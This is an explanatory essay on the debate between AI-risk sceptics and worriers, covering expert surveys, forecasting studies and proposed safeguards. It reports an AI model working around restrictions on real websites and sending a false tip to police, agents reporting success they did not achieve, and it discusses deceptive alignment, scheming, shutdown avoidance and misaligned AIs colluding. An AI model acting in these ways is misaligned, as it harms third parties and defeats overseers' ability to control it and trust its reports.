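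Salvaggio noticed that people who raised sceptical points at conferences on the risks of AGI usually apologised and insisted they weren't sceptics. The linguist Emily Bender has a similar complaint about the news. She told Prospect that interviewers treat people from the industry with awe, whether they promise wonders or warn of disasters, and put critics in a "sceptics box".

Bender helped start this line of criticism. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which described a language model as a program that combines words according to how often they appear together, without reference to meaning. They warned about biased training data, large models' energy use, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. None of these harms required the models to be intelligent, and readers were more likely to make that mistake if the models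 weren't intelligent.

### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of risk covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. Their essay describes a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could "predict" sepsis partly because a doctor had already noticed the infection.

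They would prevent accidents with methods from older branches of engineering. Operators would give an AI system access only to the files and tools it needs, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They don't want a person to approve every step, because that person would either cancel out the benefit of automation or start approving everything without looking. They expect companies to adopt most of these controls without being forced, since error-prone AI is bad for business, and want regulators to fill the gaps.

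That expectation fails if competition pushes companies to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners once competed this way, until regulation made them bear the costs of poor safety. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of four leading companies, is now ahead. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its licence after moving too aggressively, and Tesla was still facing lawsuits. This is a small sample, and cars have an unusual advantage because everyone can see a crash and knows whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that things went worse with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the companies' algorithms caused.

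They leave out military AI because so much of it is secret. That is a large omission in a discussion of arms races. Militaries also have fewer chances than car makers to learn from ordinary use, as Parnas pointed out about missile defence.

### Misuse and misalignment

Developers try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence, because a request seldom shows how the answer will be used. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to an office manager might be selling printers or trying to steal a password. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would control the purchase of dangerous materials and equipment. These measures also work against criminals who don't use AI, so they are worth having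 whatever one expects of AI.

A misaligned system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, although nobody is misusing it and nothing has broken. In the best-known thought experiment, a powerful AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

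This is a good answer for a system that misbehaves from the start, but a weaker one for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and badly once it has enough power. Such a system would pass the early tests, so its good record would be no more reassuring than the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Testers can look for deception by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems, and the defences against misuse would still be in place if they missed something. How much these checks help depends on whether the testers' methods improve as fast as the models do.

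Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because they think the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

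The comparison with an asteroid gives doubters a reason to study misalignment. Astronomers responded to a 2 per cent chance of impact by observing the asteroid with telescopes, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI's risks. But the astronomers knew exactly what to measure, while there is no agreed measurement that would show that a future AI system poses no risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject multiplying a small chance of extinction by the number of people alive. By that method, even a 1 in 1,000 chance gives an expected loss of about 8 million lives, enough to justify almost any precaution. They object that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement and differ by factors of ten or a hundred, whereas insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones. It is also uncertain whether a drastic precaution would reduce the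 danger or increase it. The first objection is a reason to distrust the 8 million figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The second is stronger, because it applies even if the figure is right.

It underlies their case against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They think the knowledge has already spread too far for this to work. If it did work, a few companies would control the technology, and a flaw in one widely used model would expose everyone who relied on it. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But they concede that if they are wrong about superintelligence, their preferred policies could make it harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course.

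"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, ordinary harms such as job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power will probably matter much more than catastrophic ones.

### Khlaaf and the standards of safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She measures AI against the reliability rules that engineers follow for aircraft and nuclear plants. Those engineers first decide how much risk is tolerable, and the maker must then show that the system meets the limit. For large airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours.

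Testing alone can't show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* an hour. They would therefore need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once they would still need about 34 years, and they would have to start again if the developer changed the system. Aircraft engineers get round this by analysing every component, adding backups and proving properties of the software. Engineers can't yet analyse a large AI model that way, because nobody wrote its rules line by line.

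Much lower standards are also hard to meet when a system works through many steps unsupervised. If an AI system has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, and any mistake spoils the result, it will finish a 100-step job correctly only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A system that catches its own mistakes will do better.

Khlaaf's standard suits systems for which engineers already achieve that reliability, such as reactor controls and weapons. It is less suitable for work that people do now. A doctor reading X-rays doesn't meet the standard for airliners either, and a hospital choosing between a doctor and a machine needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes.

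Neither comparison requires a forecast about AGI. The AI Now Institute complains that the promise of AGI skews debates about AI's current effects on society. When a company says its next model will be far better, asking how often the current one fails can seem petty.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about what a technology can do but presents it as a danger instead of a benefit. If a company says its product can read people's minds and sell them anything, a criti-hyper replies that this is terrifying, and neither checks whether the product works. A Vice podcast applied his essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to fears that AGI would launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

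The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's 2024 argument that many scholars publicly condemn the harm technology does, but then study the latest fashionable invention, which hardly anyone uses yet. This is a fair complaint about how researchers divide their time, but it can't be a rule for all of them, because some harms can only be prevented in advance. For example, spies are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt with a future quantum computer.

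*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea, "wishful worries", to fears of extinction. It argues that extreme imagined threats overshadow urgent problems and strengthen calls for unregulated progress. But the people it discusses include Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants the race to superintelligence stopped. Companies might exploit his warnings, but he is asking for the opposite of unregulated progress.

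"Criti-hype" is a useful term for a flaw in method, in which a critic takes a promoter's word for something that needs checking. The promoter's claim may still be true. In 1945, opponents of the atomic bomb accepted its builders' account of how destructive it was, and that account was correct.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had earlier worked at OpenAI for more than two years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his statement that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks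 said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who saw the dangers kept working because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

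Fortune (2026) noted that sceptics see the industry's warnings of danger as part of an effort to make its products seem all-powerful. Judging that charge requires asking separately whether the warnings are sincere, whether they are true and whom they benefit.

There is strong evidence that Coxon was sincere. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a rise in its value. He still held shares in OpenAI, but someone trying to profit by raising their price is very unlikely to have given up his Anthropic shares first. Marcus accepts that people at these companies mean what they say, and thinks Coxon's most useful contribution was to reveal this.

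Sincerity doesn't make the warnings true. Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed and what their models could do, but he had no special knowledge of how a whole species might die out, which is the part of the argument Marcus finds weakest. Coxon's forecast covers about four years and includes no number, while Hubinger's includes one and extends to 2036, so Marcus could be right about 2030 without Hubinger being wrong. And if AI killed 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, Marcus would be right about extinction, but the catastrophe would still be larger than the Second World War.

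Marcus thinks the warnings mainly benefit the companies. He argues that a decade of doom talk has made them richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more every time someone says AI will kill us all. Other critics told Axios that the companies also want regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Marcus gives no evidence that the warnings, rather than the companies' products and sales, brought in the money. Fortune (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that predictions of AGI within a few years, which need not mention extinction, help justify the spending on computers and energy.

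There is also evidence that AI companies prefer good news. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher said that staff needed much less support to publish claims about how good AI would be than claims about its downsides. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which investors are unlikely to want. In a report on the future of the field, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) also wondered whether companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity.

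AI companies may gain from a slightly different story, that AI is extremely dangerous and a responsible company must therefore build it before an irresponsible one does. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". A warning deserves more suspicion when the people giving it go on to ask for money or freedom to continue than when they resign.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the charge of hype in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website. They point out that they and others were giving the same warnings before those leaders' companies existed. They also argue that executives' motives are evidence of how far to trust the executives, but not of how a superintelligent machine would behave. That is right, but by the same reasoning a whistleblower's sacrifice can't show that the danger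 is real.

### What two surveys asked

For its report, AAAI surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them from universities and a fifth students. Of those who answered, 76 per cent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. News reports cited this result as evidence that most researchers in the field disagreed with company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said AGI could come as early as 2026.

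The question was narrower than that, since a person could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a new method. Respondents could also choose which subjects to answer questions on, and only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475. The respondents were hardly hostile to the technology. The Decoder reports that 70 per cent opposed pausing AGI research, although 82 per cent wanted AGI to be under public control if a private company built it.

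*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the second survey, which was about the dangers of AI. Field emailed 1,090 people with postgraduate training, published work or professional experience in AI, and 111 replied. About 78 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

Many of them had doubts as well:

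| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77–78% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

If 77 per cent agreed with the first statement and 43 per cent with the second, and everyone answered both questions, then at least 20 per cent of these experts thought both that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. By the same arithmetic, at least 19 per cent wanted researchers to be concerned even though they thought AGI was too far off to worry about. These views are compatible, because someone can find a danger overrated and still want specialists to monitor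 it.

The survey can't show how common this combination is among AI researchers in general. Nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not reply, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field did the work.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety theory. Some 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but people who find an idea implausible also tend not to read about it. The most worried respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less than the others about practical machine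 learning.

### A field that agrees with itself

AI safety researchers often work in or near the companies whose products worry them. Transformer describes a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members share funders, offices, friends and sometimes partners. Much of their funding comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and considers AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Transformer's criticism comes from within this community, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors.

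The arrangement has practical causes. The most capable models belong to companies, and universities can't afford to train them. Most academics ignored the subject until recently, so the people who took it seriously built their own institutions. They publish quickly online because models change so fast that three months is a long wait for a review.

People who chose a field because they fear powerful AI may be too ready to see signs of it. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. Company lawyers and publicity staff also narrow the research. A former OpenAI employee said their reviews influenced which projects people were willing to start.

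Shared beliefs also affect how much weight an outsider should give to many warnings. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, and thinks an insider is one and a half times as likely to sound the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. One warning should raise that chance to about 14 per cent, and ten independent warnings should raise it to about 87 per cent. But if all ten people read the same books, joined the same companies and persuaded one another, their warnings count for little more than one. The real figure is somewhere between 14 and 87 per cent, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had seen some evidence of their own.

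One practical reason to include doubters is that a researcher who expects a model to fail for dull reasons will look for a fault in the experiment before concluding that the model is scheming. But critics of AI have shared beliefs and friends too. Some safety researchers are quick to report scheming that isn't there, and Salvaggio might be just as prone to missing a real case.

### The critics' claims at the end of 2026

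Some of the critics' claims about AI's abilities are now out of date. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. That same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast a computer can multiply very large grids of numbers, a question researchers had worked on for decades. Nobody can find such proofs by imitating the style of mathematics papers. These results refute Salvaggio's suggestion that people mistake better presentation for better reasoning, as well as the wider claim that language models can only repeat what they have read.

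Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument never depended on AI being bad at research. They said that even sudden leaps in ability would take a long time to change the economy. They also thought AI would leave people far behind in only a few kinds of work, and mathematics may be one of them. A mathematician can check a proof without running a clinical trial or rebuilding a factory, so progress in mathematics can be much faster than in medicine or manufacturing. Two of their predictions would test the argument better. They predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

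The concerns about reliability have held up well. On 17 November, the research group Epoch AI published results from tests based on its own staff's work, and none of the six models met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests, or benchmarks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault if AI is used to check AI. But the tasks came from one organisation, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

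On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

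Both camps can find support in this episode. The company withdrew the access once it understood the problem, much as Narayanan and Kapoor said the owners of a law-breaking robot would, and an ordinary spam filter dealt with the false tip. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that a system would have to work well in harmless settings before anyone used it in important ones, and here the false tip went to the police during testing. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A system that works around restrictions is unreliable in the sense that concerns Khlaaf, and it is also doing, on a very small scale, what Hubinger fears from a much more capable one.

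Better AI may even strengthen Salvaggio's warning about trust, because people who have just read that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis will find it harder to believe that it could get an invoice wrong. Suppose an office gets 1,000 answers from a system that is wrong 1 time in 10. The staff check every answer and miss five of the 100 mistakes. A newer system is wrong only 1 time in 100, and the staff are so impressed that they stop checking. In the next 1,000 answers they miss all ten mistakes, twice as many as before.

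## Artificial intelligence: where optimists and pessimists agree on safeguards

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about the danger from AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent.

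Many of the sceptics found even their own low figures worrying. In November 2025, despite the wide gap between the two sides, some of the best-known optimists and pessimists about AI published a list of safeguards they all wanted.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy about a hundredth of its present size.

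The eleven worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

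The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median forecast only rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the sceptics.

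The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

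The effect is so small partly because nobody can reasonably expect new evidence to push their forecast in a particular direction. Anyone who did should change the forecast at once. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried person who starts at 25 per cent considers an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these average 25 per cent. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent, with an equally informative question, would move to 3.4 or 0.4 per cent. Most of the time, the worried person would end up near 30 per cent and the sceptic below 1.

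The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Modest differences on each point can produce a much larger difference in the overall estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly. Someone who gives each a 67 per cent chance of going badly, assuming the earlier ones have, gets 0.67⁴, or about 20 per cent. Someone who gives each a 19 per cent chance gets about 0.13 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of three and a half at each step but about 150 overall.

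The two groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out after people arrived on their continents. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps. A test in 2030 is unlikely to settle differences like these.

The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and about extinction in particular.

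One sceptic disliked the label because it implied a lack of concern about risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance. That is right for any measure worth taking even at 1 per cent, but it can't be right for every measure, because the expected-harm formula makes a burdensome precaution worth far more at 25 per cent than at 1.

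### A check on the forecasters

Superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI's progress. A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to what happened on four measures of AI progress, while specialists had given 24.6 per cent. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

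Specialists may expect more of the technology in their own field. That made their forecasts less wrong than superforecasters' about AI but more wrong about clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

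The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how much existential risk they expected. The sceptics' poor record on AI progress is a reason to discount their view of when AI will surpass people, but it is little evidence of whether such a system would want to kill everyone or be able to.

### A joint essay by two rival camps

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, and readers soon treated the two works as opposites.

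In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* based on conversations with both camps, and the others revised it until it expressed their views.

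The essay uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. Both camps expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because whatever AI can't do will delay the rest. If AI did half of a project instantly, for example, the project would still take half as long as before.

Both sides also accepted that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. AI 2027 described its arrival in that period as more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, but they agreed that its early arrival would mean their framework had failed.

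The authors agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat the best people on all the benchmarks then in common use. But none of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time, whereas an AI system might get lost on the website, book nothing and then report success.

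They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 team only just agreed, with median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

### Why each camp wants the same safeguards

Both camps say that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. They want more research on it and, in the meantime, want every AI system treated as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one safeguard among several and expect ordinary controls to provide much of the protection. AI 2027 predicts that those controls will fail once AI is superhuman, so it treats alignment as irreplaceable. Both camps could fund the same laboratory to study how a model works internally.

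Neither camp would let today's AI run nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on its own. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it is enough that a system that makes rare but terrible mistakes is unfit for such jobs, even if it has no hidden aims. The AI 2027 team also worries about giving power to a system that might use it against people. They would consider handing over important decisions one day, after rigorous proof that the system was safe, but they say nobody is close to such proof.

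The essay also calls for companies to disclose their safety measures, for regular independent audits, and for better protection of whistleblowers and outside researchers. The hospital sepsis tool, which had looked good in its maker's own tests, shows why Narayanan and Kapoor would want outside auditors. For the AI 2027 authors, an audit during training might reveal a dangerous system before the company began using it. The essay doesn't say whether an auditor could stop a release. If one could, audits would become a kind of licensing, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

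Governments need their own experts under either forecast. If AI spreads slowly, officials have to help hospitals, power companies and schools prepare for new kinds of attack. If it improves very quickly, they have to notice in time to respond.

The two camps differ most in their reasons for worrying about a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so fast that their abilities far exceed what anyone outside the company knows about. AI 2027 warns of this because it considers it likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world data would slow it down, but they have written that they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if AI starts to improve itself. If a company hid that development, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose the evidence that could correct them, and so would governments that had relied on their advice.

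### The forecast that 2026 overtook

The authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast failed after only a year. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis jointly to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, so one could question how independent that discovery was. But the proof about multiplying grids of numbers, which OpenAI's AI generated in the same month, leaves little doubt that AI can make independent discoveries, at least in mathematics.

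The authors' forecast that AI would speed up AI research before strong AGI, though not dramatically, is also in doubt. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that, after that report, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario put the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, and that the world should also be ready for most things to look normal in 2029.

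None of the safeguards depended on AI being bad at science. An audit is at least as useful for a system that can prove famous theorems, and the reason a government would want people who understand such systems is now clearer. The reason for keeping AI away from critical systems also still applies, because a system that excels at mathematics can still be unreliable at running a power station.

But the agreement depended on having time. The two camps could set aside their argument about strong AGI because both expected several more years without it, and they planned to use those years to develop measurements that would show which of them was right. If Kokotajlo's new date is correct, they have about a year, and auditors can't train staff or governments hire experts much faster because the forecast has changed.

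Narayanan and Kapoor complained in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps supported. Some companies have made promises of their own. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported in September that Dario Amodei had promised outside evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said his company would also accept evaluators "with employee-like access". A company can withdraw a voluntary promise more easily than a government can repeal a law, and the company decides what the evaluators may publish unless it agrees otherwise.

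### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor made that complaint in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary measures, including rules to stop companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary when it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, when it burdens people who aren't causing the harm, or when it bypasses the normal democratic process. They don't reject every such measure, but they think a measure needs a stronger case the more of these features it has.

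They doubt that nonproliferation would work for AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. The main methods for building AI are public. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones gains a few months. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict downloadable models too, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries.

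Such restrictions could also do harm. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules, sought a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the restrictions had lasted, ordinary users would have had weaker protection against criminals.

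Resilience, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, would protect society wherever an attack came from. For years, "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail, have found security flaws faster than any person. Anyone can download them, but defenders use them too and have the advantage of knowing their own systems from the inside. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA.

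Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet went through a rough period in which teenagers could shut down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger now. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. This is a serious weakness in their case, because a cruder plan that the current government can carry out may protect people more than one that needs a better government. They reply that nonproliferation alone is brittle, because one discovery that makes powerful models cheap to train would break it and leave a society that relied on it unprepared.

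*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 team wrote before the joint essay, agrees that ordinary controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, but argues that they would fail against a much more capable system. A good password and some care with email will stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined national intelligence service. People who have to worry about foreign spies check their staff's loyalty as well as securing their computers. Similarly, the team wants to make sure that a superhuman AI has no wish to harm people.

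Resilience relies on several layers of defence. If three independent layers each stop 60 per cent of attacks, only 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get through all three. That works against criminals with ordinary skills, but an attacker clever enough to defeat one layer by outthinking its designers would probably defeat the other two in the same way.

Using AI for defence might not help either. If the defender's system is also misaligned, the two systems could make a deal, as happens in the worst ending of *AI 2027*. This argument depends entirely on AI becoming that capable, and the *AI 2027* team accepts that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if it doesn't.

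The conflict is clearest when the measures each side rejects are compared with one that both accept. Narayanan and Kapoor reject government limits on which models companies may release. AI 2027 rejects relying on defensive AI instead of restrictions. The table uses invented values for each measure. In it, the believer puts the chance of superhuman AI within a decade at 70 per cent, and the doubter puts it at 5 per cent.

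| | If superhuman AI comes soon | If AI stays normal | Worth to believer | Worth to doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | +10 | +5 | +8.5 | +5.25 |
| Limits on releasing models | +100 | −10 | +67 | −4.5 |
| Defensive AI instead of limits | −50 | +20 | −29 | +16.5 |

Audits do some good in either future, so the believer and the doubter can both support them without settling their argument. The other two measures, limits and reliance on defensive AI, each help in one future and do harm in the other. Limits become worth having at a probability of about 9 per cent, and relying on defensive AI stops being worth it at about 29 per cent. The believer and the doubter each see only one of these two measures as good, while someone whose estimate falls between those figures would see merit in both and have to choose.

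Even if both sides agreed on the probability, they would still disagree, because Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that limits would hold. If rivals caught up within months, the benefit in the first column might be 5 instead of 100, and the limits would be worth only 0.5 even to the believer. The AI 2027 team disputes the harm in the second column. It says it doesn't want to ban downloadable models while leaving large companies alone. It prefers rules for the companies and treaties between countries, which it thinks would also keep a few firms from concentrating power.

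In July 2026 the team published Plan A, a follow-up to *AI 2027* that sets out what they think the world should do. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on it, also uses the name for a global pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Such a pause would go well beyond anything in the joint essay.

### Safety papers and ethics papers

There is a wider division between "AI safety", which has mostly studied how future systems might escape control, and "AI ethics", which has mostly studied present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Arnold and Toner (2024) warned in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that this feud was helping technology companies defeat regulation of any kind. They proposed measures that each side could support for its own reasons, including outside audits, a public record of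 AI accidents and better ways of testing AI. They also wanted clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm, a measure the 2025 essay leaves out.

In their March 2026 paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such common ground in the research itself. They describe four ways the fields deal with each other. Researchers can attack the other side, ignore it, share a conference with it while talking past it, or engage in "critical bridging", which means working on shared problems without hiding the disagreements.

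The two researchers collected 1,770 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the websites of laboratories and researchers. They used software to find common topics, then drew up separate lists of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists combined. When an ethics paper fitted a safety category, or the reverse, they took this as a sign of a shared problem.

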